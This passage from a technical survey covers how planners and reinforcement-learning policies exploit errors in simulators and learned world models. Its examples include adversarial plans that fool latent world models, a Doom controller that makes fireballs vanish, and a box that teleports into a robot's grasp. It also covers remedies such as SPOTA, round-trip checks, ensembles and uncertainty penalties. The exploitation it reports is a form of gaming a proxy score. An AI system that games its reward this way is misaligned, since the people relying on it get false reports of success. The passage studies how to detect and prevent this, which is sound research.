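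Skalse and colleagues make the same caveat about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is to underrate some excellent but obscure behaviour that no optimiser would find. Both theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot with a camera can receive a practically unlimited number of different observations. The theorem applies most directly to methods that adjust a policy continuously, because they can move towards a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. For a fixed list of candidates, the only way to find out whether the model reverses a ranking is to measure it.

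Ariq and Ahmad compared how a learned model and a physics simulator ranked policies on two tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, treating the simulator as reality. For each task they trained 45 policies, scored each one with 128 rollouts in the learned model, and ran each one for 50 episodes in the simulator. The rank correlations were 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, which means the model put about 2% and 10% of the 990 pairs of policies in the wrong order. Some of these reversals may be noise between nearly equal policies.

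They then drew random pools of candidates and picked the highest-scoring policy from each. As the pools grew from 8 to 32 policies, the average regret on the walker rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale. On the cheetah, it was about 0.001 with 8 policies and fell further as the pools grew. Both models reversed some pairs of policies, but the reversals led to much regret only on the walker.

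The biases partly cancelled. For walker checkpoints from the same training run, the two errors in a pair differed by only about 11% of their sum, and 4.4% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from different random seeds. For the cheetah, the difference was 67% of the sum, and errors cancelled slightly less between checkpoints from the same run than between other pairs. A developer therefore can't assume that related policies share their errors.

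### The simulator as a random draw

The results above apply to a single, fixed wrong model. Another approach treats the model as random, because engineers who had collected other recordings, or measured a friction coefficient on another day, would have built a slightly different simulator. This randomness causes the simulation optimization bias, which Muratore and colleagues proved can't be negative.

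As before, $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is a policy's average return in $n$ randomly drawn simulators and $J(\theta)$ its average over all possible ones. For any policy fixed in advance, the draw is fair, so $E[\hat J_n(\theta)] = J(\theta)$. The best policy for the drawn simulators scores at least as well in them as any fixed policy does, including the one that is best overall, $\theta^*$. Taking averages over the draw shows that the bias, the left side minus the right, is at least zero:

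$$E\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; E\big[\hat J_n(\theta^*)\big] = J(\theta^*) = \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the maximum of the averages.

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor, and a simulator with a grippy floor is as likely as one with a slippery floor. A careful policy succeeds 70% of the time on either floor. A fast policy succeeds 100% of the time on the grippy floor and 20% on the slippery one, or 60% on average, so the careful policy is truly better.

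A developer with one simulator picks the fast policy half the time, when it scores 100%, and otherwise picks the careful one, which scores 70%. The winning score averages 85%, 15 points above the best achievable rate. With two independently drawn simulators, the developer picks the fast policy only if both have grippy floors. The winning score then averages 77.5%, which halves the bias to 7.5 points.

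### The optimality gap and SPOTA

The developer would also like to know how much better another policy could have been. Muratore and colleagues call this the optimality gap of a candidate $\theta^c$, $G(\theta^c) = J(\theta^*) - J(\theta^c)$. It is the regret, measured over the whole range of simulators. Nobody can compute it directly, because $\theta^*$ is unknown, but an estimate is available:

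$$\hat G_n(\theta^c) = \max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta) - \hat J_n(\theta^c).$$

The developer draws $n$ fresh simulators, finds the best policy for them, and measures how far it beats the candidate there. Because that policy is tailored to those simulators, the result overestimates the candidate's true gap on average, by exactly the simulation optimization bias. In the example, the careful policy has a true gap of zero. On one fresh simulator, the best policy beats it by 30 points half the time and by nothing otherwise, so the average estimate is 15 points, which equals the bias found above. This error is on the safe side because it overstates the possible loss. The simulators must be new, since a candidate compared only on those it was optimised for would appear to have no gap.

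Muratore and colleagues turned this estimate into a rule for when to stop training, in an algorithm called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment). Each round has these steps:

1. Draw a set of simulators with random masses, friction and other parameters, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
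3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in that reference's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record the differences in return.
4. Resample those differences many times to obtain an upper confidence bound on their average.
5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold $\beta$. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

Training may produce a reference policy that is worse than the candidate, which would make the gap negative. The algorithm then searches the other reference policies for a better one and, if there is none, sets the gap to zero. The estimated gap can therefore be too small if all the reference policies are poor. The method also takes a lot of computation, because most of the training goes into policies that will never run on the robot.

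They tested the resulting policies on two real machines without further training. The first uses two motors to tilt a plate and bring a ball to its centre, and each policy had 40 trials, five from each of eight starting positions. The second moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and each policy had 10 trials. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and all of the pole trials. Policies trained across random simulators transferred in most cases.

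The experiments support training on varied simulators more than the stopping rule. EPOpt, an existing method included in the comparison, also randomises the simulator but has no such rule, and its policies usually transferred too. The trials also couldn't test whether the estimated gap was right, since nobody knows the best possible policy for the real machine.

The guarantee holds only for a new simulator drawn from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues state that this distribution has to cover the real system, which nobody can guarantee. The difference between simulation and reality was larger for the cart than for the plate, which they attribute to effects missing from every simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the simulation optimization bias with the correlation between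 simulated and real performance, which can only be measured with real rollouts. Those rollouts provide information about errors that all the simulators share. If a team applied the same estimate to ten world models trained on ten sets of recordings, and all ten rendered a near miss as a firm grasp, the candidate and its rivals would benefit alike and the estimated gap would stay small.

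## Planners that search until they find the model's errors

A planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal. It generates its own candidates and selects from far more candidates than a checkpoint sweep does.

Most recent studies of planning use latent world models, which don't generate video. An encoder network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, its features, and the model predicts how given actions will change them. The developer supplies an image of the goal. The planner rates each plan by the squared distance between the features predicted at its end and those of the goal image, and a smaller distance is better.

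### The cross-entropy method

The usual way to search is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It maintains a bell curve over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for every action. With typical settings, a search has these steps:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from the bell curve.
2. Run each one through the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the bell curve to those 30.
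5. Repeat until there have been 30 iterations, then return the mean of the bell curve as the plan.

The search scores 9,000 sequences in thirty rounds of 300. CEM draws each new batch from around the previous winners, so it selects repeatedly, whereas picking the best of 9,000 random sequences would select only once. If some of the winners score well only because the model mispredicts a certain movement, most of the next 300 sequences will contain that movement, and those that exaggerate it may score even better.

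CEM produces a plan after every iteration, so researchers can execute each one and see how real performance changes as the search gets longer.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran this test on released world models, using physics simulators in place of the real world. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a network, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat with 99% confidence. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

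The clearest case is the Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The agent plans 25 actions using the world model DINO-WM, then executes them without replanning. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so a developer watching only that number would have thought the plans were still improving.

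Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single iterations to test how well the model could still distinguish them. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At iteration 20, it was only 44%. This fraction plays the same role as the shrinkage factor $\lambda$ in the example of the fifty checkpoints, but here the rest of the predicted difference is model error.

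Planners can be compared by their adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the plan solved after at least one iteration.

| Task and world model | Success at best iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube, LeWM | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 80% | 77% | 7% |

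In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom is another navigation task with a door. The adversarial rate is higher than one would expect from the fall in success because it counts a problem as lost even if only one of the thirty plans solved it. On Wall, 82% of problems had a working plan at some iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. The rate therefore combines a steady decline with plans that alternate between success and failure. In both cases the model ranks a failing plan above a working one, which is the kind of reversal the theory predicts.

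Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages candidate plans, giving more weight to those with better scores. Seven combinations had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of at most 8%. Four of the seven involve Wall, whose released training data contained a mistake. The other three are Cube with each planner (16% and 17%) and Reacher, a two-jointed arm (47%).

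But more search often helps. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared searches of 320 and 9,000 sequences on three tasks with two world models, and the larger search produced better plans in all six cases. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, success without replanning rose from 16% to 65%. Zhang and Li used a different DINO-WM checkpoint from Tian and colleagues. They also tested only two search sizes, so they could have missed a peak in performance between them.

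Other planners use the model's gradients to find the change in each action that lowers the cost fastest. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked one such planner on a maze task for a four-legged robot. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90, while the gap between true and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The same model could still rank recorded action sequences, with a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and true error, but the correlation was −0.03 among the planner's optimised sequences. Part of this drop may come from the narrower range of the optimised sequences, as with closely matched checkpoints.

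*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports that successes fell from 9 to 7 out of 16 as one planning decision received more updates. Both losses came from the same scene, so this is weak evidence.

### Why clipping and detectors miss the bad plans

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. The agent moves two units on screen for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position. The planner then chose actions that were too large. The model's validation loss looked normal, presumably because the held-out recordings contain the same mistake.

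One remedy is to clip every action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range. The bad plans there combine in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicts, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 77% to 70%.

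A team might instead try to detect bad plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had already solved and measured how often various scores rated a failing plan more suspicious than a working one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance from the predicted end to the training data | 47% | 46% |
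| Best of several other novelty detectors | 56% | 63% |

The planner chose each plan because its predicted end resembled the goal, which is an ordinary scene, so a novelty detector applied to the predicted end has nothing unusual to detect. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Measures based on the size of the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at 61% and 63%, but reached at most 56% on Cube.

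### Reading the actions back

A planner can check more than a plan's predicted end state, because the plan's actions should also explain each predicted movement along the way. If an action is to move ten units right but the model predicts a state five units to the right, the action and the prediction disagree. Tian and colleagues propose a round-trip check that penalises such disagreements during the search.

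It builds on Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, who trained an inverse model to infer the action that connects two successive states and penalised plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. The models that Tian and colleagues study predict only one state for every five actions, so the individual actions can't be recovered. An agent that steps left and then twice right ends up in the same place as one that steps twice right and then left. On TwoRoom, an inverse network explained 96% of the variance in the sum of the five actions and none of the variance in the single actions. The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums:

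$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat c)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}\,r(a).$$

Here $H$ is the number of five-action blocks, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, and $g$ is the inverse network's estimate of that sum from the predicted states $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$. The planner minimises $\tilde c$ instead of the predicted cost $\hat c$. The ratio of standard deviations, taken over the current candidates, puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The check only has to add enough extra penalty to a bad plan to outweigh its falsely low cost, so it can help without identifying every bad plan.

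After 30 iterations without replanning, the check raised CEM's success from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. On Wall, it did better than stopping CEM at its best iteration (56%) or penalising disagreement among five predictors (61%). With MPPI and another model, JEPA-WM, the check raised success on Wall from 56% to 94%. The inverse network trained in minutes and added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

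The mislabelled data are a useful test of the check because the planner can also be measured after the labels are corrected. Retraining the model on corrected positions brought the planner's success rate to between 82% and 85%. The check came close to this with the faulty model and no information about what was wrong.

But when Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall. A long enough search may also find plans that pass the inverse network's check and still fail. The check did not significantly help the planners with low adversarial rates, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, success fell from 67% to 52%. A developer should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough, but the test needs a simulator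 or robot that can restart from the same state after every iteration.

### Retraining the model, or staying close to its data

Another approach is to train the world model on the sequences it predicts wrongly. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. In online world modelling, they ran a gradient planner's action sequences in the simulator and trained the model on the outcomes. In adversarial world modelling, which needs no simulator, they shifted recorded features and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original next state anyway.

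| Task | Original model | Online training | Adversarial training | Original model with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

The first three columns of results use the gradient planner, and all the results include replanning. Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze. Each result comes from 50 trials, so the standard error of a difference is about eight points, and small gains on the other two tasks remain possible. Agrawal and colleagues also trained for only one pass over the new trajectories. They conclude that missing data are not the main problem, and that adversarial training works by smoothing the cost surface, which leaves fewer false minima where the planner can get stuck.

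They also describe CEM as robust to model error, because its predicted and true costs stayed close. But they measured this on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of zero for CEM with DINO-WM. The same planner and model lost half of their solved problems on Wall, so robustness on one task is weak evidence of robustness on another.

An older remedy leaves the model unchanged and keeps the plan close to the model's training data. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a second network $g$ to remove artificial noise from short windows $x$ of recorded states and actions. The network makes larger corrections to less familiar windows, so they subtracted $\alpha\|g(x)-x\|^2$ from the plan's predicted return, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the correction $g(x)-x$ points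 towards more common data, so the planner can use it to move an unfamiliar plan back towards the training data.

They first tried the penalty on a simulated chemical reactor whose output had to rise from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. Without the penalty, the planner changed the valves abruptly and the reactor's pressure exceeded its limit, even though the model was trained on half a million steps of operation. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under hand-designed controllers. On a simulated running cheetah, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though with standard deviations of about 3,000. A gradient planner failed completely without the penalty but reached 12,796 with it.

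The penalty also discourages good but unfamiliar plans. When Boney and colleagues used the penalty while still collecting training data, their agents learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes. The round-trip check accepts an unfamiliar plan as long as its actions match its predicted movements.

Planners can also stay near the data by taking candidate plans from a generator trained on recorded trajectories. Liu and colleagues trained one to propose plans for a given goal, and used the world model only to choose among them. Success on the maze task rose from 68% to 79% with about an eightieth of the planning computation. Five short gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal, raised it to 89%.

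*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for a planner that picks intermediate goals. Recorded actions had a final-stage error of 0.216 in the paper's model. CEM found actions with an error of 0.011, which looked far better than the recorded solution but produced poor intermediate goals. Drawing candidates from around recorded actions raised success from 39% to 49% on Push-T goals 50 steps away, and from 15% to 33% at 75 steps.

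### What replanning repairs and what it hides

Zhang and Li measured success with and without replanning from new camera images. The table gives their results for JEPA-WM.

| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 62% | 90% | 77% | 91% |
| Push-T | 13% | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| Wall | 27% | 55% | 74% | 88% |

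With replanning, the planner solves nearly all PointMaze episodes at both search sizes, which hides how poorly the model ranks candidate action sequences. After the small search, 90% of episodes had a successful sequence among the final candidates, but the model's top choice succeeded in only 56%. After the large search, the top choice did no better than a random final candidate. Zhang and Li therefore recommend also reporting success without replanning. The standard protocol for Wall also hides the problem, because it stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans get worse. Under that protocol, Tian and colleagues found that CEM solved 88% of problems by its second plan without the round-trip check and 89% with it.

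Some of the benefit of replanning is unrelated to model error. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a planner using a learned model solved an average of 33.7 of 64 pushing tasks when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned at every fourth. A planner using the exact simulator lost about as many tasks from the same change, even though it had no model error to correct. Replanning every fourth step with four times as many search rounds solved 34.2 tasks on average, though the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results.

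Replanning also did not compensate for errors in the model's physics. When the table was more slippery than in training, planning with the learned model solved only 4 to 23 tasks, even with a new plan at every step, while planning with the exact simulator still solved 44 to 56.

Frequent replanning can make results worse. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), searching again after every block of actions instead of every five blocks lowered CEM's average success from 61.5% to 40.5%. Boney and colleagues had suggested that this may happen because each search usually starts from the previous solution, so the planner keeps optimising against the same errors. That can't be the whole explanation here, because success fell further, to 34%, when each search started afresh. Caselli and colleagues found that the best schedule depends on the distance to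 the goal. Keeping the original intermediate goals raised success from 49% to 64% for goals 50 steps away, but lowered it from 33% to 22% at 75 steps, where the first plan was less reliable.

A compromise is to replan only when the observed state drifts from the predicted one. *AdaReP* (2026) reports 36 successes in 50 trials on a real robot arm with this rule and 34 in 50 with replanning at every step. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the rule used over 80% fewer model queries.

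## Policies trained inside a world model

If a policy learns to exploit an error in the world model during reinforcement learning, it repeats the exploit in every later run, whereas a planner that exploits an error spoils only one plan.

With unlimited rollouts, the score is $J + b$, where $J$ is real success and $b$ is model bias, so an update can raise the score by increasing either term. An untrained policy usually has a lot of room to improve $J$. Once the policy is close to its maximum $J$, small changes barely affect $J$, and further increases in the score come mostly from $b$.

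Suppose a policy differs from the one in the recordings only in speed, and $\theta$ measures how much faster it moves. Its real success rate is $0.7 - 0.2(\theta-1)^2$, so a moderate increase in speed helps and a large one hurts. The world model is exact at the recorded speed, but its bias grows as $0.1\theta^2$.

| $\theta$ | Real success rate | World-model score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
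| 0.5 | 65% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% |

Training raises the score until it peaks at $\theta = 2$. Over the same range, the real success rate rises from 50% to 70% and then falls back to 50%. Testing the model on held-out recordings does not reveal this decline, because the recordings all come from $\theta = 0$, where the model has no error. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) explains the failure of cross-validation in the same way. Cross-validation can show that a model is accurate on data like its training data, but the policy moves to states where such data are scarce.

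Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound that includes this movement. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's average one-step error on states that the data-collecting policy visits, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since then. For rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of $\gamma$,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

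With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 1%, the bracket is 5.8 out of a maximum return of 10, and 4.0 of that comes from the change in the policy. The bound assumes the worst case for how the model generalises. Janner and colleagues measured the model's error and found that it grew as the policy moved away from the model's training data, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

### A game without fireballs

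The best-known case of model exploitation comes from the video game Doom. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a level in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a recurrent network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

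In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. The controller also received the network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To fix this, they made the generated game less predictable. The network outputs probabilities for the next frame, and a temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested them in the real game, where a player acting at random survives for 210 steps on average.

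| Temperature | Score in generated game | Score in real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with the two highest scores in the generated game did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, the generated game is largely responsible, because its monsters never fire whatever the player does. Any controller gets a nearly perfect score there, so training doesn't teach it to dodge. At higher temperatures the fireballs return and move more erratically, and a trick that depends on one exact prediction stops working reliably. Too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn. The generated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a developer can't use them to find the right temperature and has to test in the real game.

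### A box that moves by itself

Larger and more realistic models have similar faults. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a video model with 1.4 billion parameters on 16.5 hours of unscripted recordings from a humanoid robot. They then trained policies from scratch inside the model to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The policies found at least two exploits. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box drifted towards it.

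Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot to record what happens after such movements. They then trained the model further on the new recordings and all the earlier ones, trained new policies and repeated the process. Seven rounds added between 0.2 and 1.0 hours of data each, 4.4 hours in total. Videos generated before and after this further training show that the model stopped moving the box in response to those actions, but they don't measure how much the extra data improved real performance.

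The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded once. Exploitation may have contributed to that result, but there are other possible causes. PPO learns from the total reward of whole rollouts, whereas the main method uses a second, smaller model to calculate how a change in each action would affect the reward. PPO also learned less efficiently inside the world model, even with 25 million simulated steps compared with the main method's 4 million, so its policy may have been poor there too. In another task, where a four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal, PPO at first settled on repeatedly approaching and avoiding the cube to collect a small reward, because of a flaw in the reward rather than in the predicted physics.

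The trials also don't establish that training in the world model beat imitation. The policy trained in the world model succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, with a 95% interval of 44% to 97%, and a policy that only copied demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10.

### Real gains despite false successes

Training a policy in an imperfect world model can still help a great deal. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between a world model's rollouts and reality, such as a grasp that succeeds only in the generated video.

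Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of improving OpenVLA-OFT policies, each with 2,500 runs per task suite in the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality. One used the runs directly for reinforcement learning. WMPO, an earlier method, used them to train a world model, then trained the policy inside it without updating the model. WoVR did the same but updated the world model once during policy training and started some rollouts close to the difficult part of the task. They also tested WMPO and WoVR on two real robot arms, with 90 trials per method on each arm.

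| Test | Starting policy | Direct training | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 44.6% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 88.1% | 89.7% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| Franka arm | 51.1% | – | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Piper arm | 15.5% | – | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO takes no special precautions against false successes, and it still beat direct training on the same number of simulator runs. On the Franka arm, WoVR's lead over WMPO is more than twice its standard error. On the Piper arm, WoVR's 10-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

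False successes affected the training. Before the update to the world model, the policy's success rate inside the model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged. The example with $\theta$ shows the same pattern, in which the score keeps improving after training stops being useful.

### Limits on policy change

Most modern algorithms already restrict each update. GRPO, which WoVR and several related methods use, runs a group of rollouts and gives each one an advantage $A$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For each action, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The update then maximises the average of

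$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the given range. Once a well-rewarded action has become more likely by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the policy gains nothing from increasing it further in that update.

But the old policy here is the one from the previous update, so the limit moves with the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, ten updates could make an action about six times as likely. Small steps would still take the policy in the example from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 2$. Kurutach and colleagues saw this in a simulated swimming robot trained with a single learned model and TRPO, an algorithm that strictly limits each update. By the end of each round of training, the predicted return had risen while the real return had fallen.

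A penalty on the distance from a fixed reference policy limits how much the policy can change in training. The usual form is $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes. A policy that starts at 40% success has to change a lot to become good, and a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation of the world model may also prevent that improvement.

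### Ensembles and stopping by vote

Kurutach and colleagues' remedy was to train several models on the same data, each with different initial weights and a different order of examples. At every simulated step, a randomly chosen model predicts the next state, so an exploit that works in only one of five models fails most of the time. Using the mean or median of the predictions worked less well, and on a simulated running cheetah it didn't prevent performance from falling late in training.

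The models also vote on when to stop. After every five updates, the algorithm calculates the share of the $K$ models in which the policy has improved,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat J_k(\theta_{\text{new}}) > \hat J_k(\theta_{\text{old}})\big],$$

and continues while this share is above 70%. With five models, at least four have to agree. If the policy keeps failing the vote for 25 updates, training pauses, the policy collects new data in the real environment (here a physics simulator), and all the models train again.

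The method matched algorithms that use no model, with about a hundredth of the data. Performance also improved as the number of models grew from one to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the harder tasks. In a separate comparison, using the models' vote to decide when to stop worked better than stopping once the policy's real performance no longer improved. Kurutach and colleagues suggest that the real-performance rule was too strict, leaving the policy little room to explore and the models with poorer data to learn from. This finding applies to a system that keeps collecting data, and it doesn't mean that a developer should ignore real performance when choosing the final policy.

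The policy trains on the same models that vote, so the vote isn't an independent test. A developer could reserve some models for the vote, which would catch exploits that depend on one model's peculiarities. Even then, the vote would miss exploits of errors that all the models share.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

A developer can also make uncertain parts of the model less rewarding. If $u(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, the policy trains on the reduced reward

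$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

MOPO, a 2020 algorithm for learning from a fixed dataset, applies this kind of penalty and estimates uncertainty with an ensemble. MOReL, from the same year, instead stops a rollout when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which keeps the policy in parts of the task that the dataset covers well.

In the example, suppose $u$ is $\theta^2$ and the developer subtracts $\lambda\theta^2$ from the whole score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty cancels the bias exactly and training ends at the true best, 70%. With $\lambda = 0.3$, it ends at $\theta = 0.5$ with 65%, because the penalty also discourages useful changes. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) criticise both algorithms for this, arguing that they give up some ability to generalise to gain robustness.

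The penalty is also too small when the model is wrong but confident. On the humanoid task, Amigo and colleagues compared the spread of each model's predictions with its actual error. The spread was about two-thirds of the error for the large video model but only about a quarter for the smaller one, so a penalty based on the smaller model's spread would have greatly understated its error. A policy trained wholly inside that model succeeded in none of its 10 real trials.

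Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to recognise bad predictions. To make its training data, they generated short clips from recorded actions and compared them with the real video, using measures of motion, depth, image features and picture quality. The network learned to predict the combined result, a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, without seeing the real video. The reward for each chunk of eight actions then becomes

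$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

On 50 human-labelled clips, the network gave a hallucinated clip a higher score than one without hallucinations 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by picture quality alone did worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better.

The penalty had a mixed effect on the policies. Chen and colleagues used WoVR's world model without the later update and trained each policy for 200 steps, with and without the penalty.

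| LIBERO suite | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The penalty clearly helped only on Spatial, and the policy did slightly worse with it on Goal. A stronger penalty, $\alpha = 1$, raised the Goal result to 66.2%, but Chen and colleagues found this value by comparing several strengths on the same suite, so some of the gain may be luck. On a real humanoid robot, the starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. The largest difference, between HaWMPO and the starting policy, is only about 1.3 standard errors.

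GRPO's reward scaling weakens this penalty. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is a false success with $H = 0.5$ and the other seven fail. With $\alpha = 0.3$, its reward drops from 1 to 0.85. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in the same proportion, so the advantage is 2.5 either way and the penalty has no effect. The penalty matters only when the group also contains successes with lower $H$. If every rollout in the group succeeds, the rewards differ only because of $H$, and GRPO scales even small differences up to full strength. The formula also can't correct false failures, because their reward is already zero.

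### Short rollouts

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short so that model errors have less time to accumulate. In MBPO (model-based policy optimization), Janner and colleagues start each rollout from a state that the real system has visited, let the current policy act in the model for only $k$ steps, and train on many of these rollouts.

Let $\varepsilon_{m'}$ be the model's one-step error on states that the current policy visits. With rewards of at most 1 per step, their bound on how far these rollouts can overstate the real return simplifies to

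$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_{m'}\right].$$

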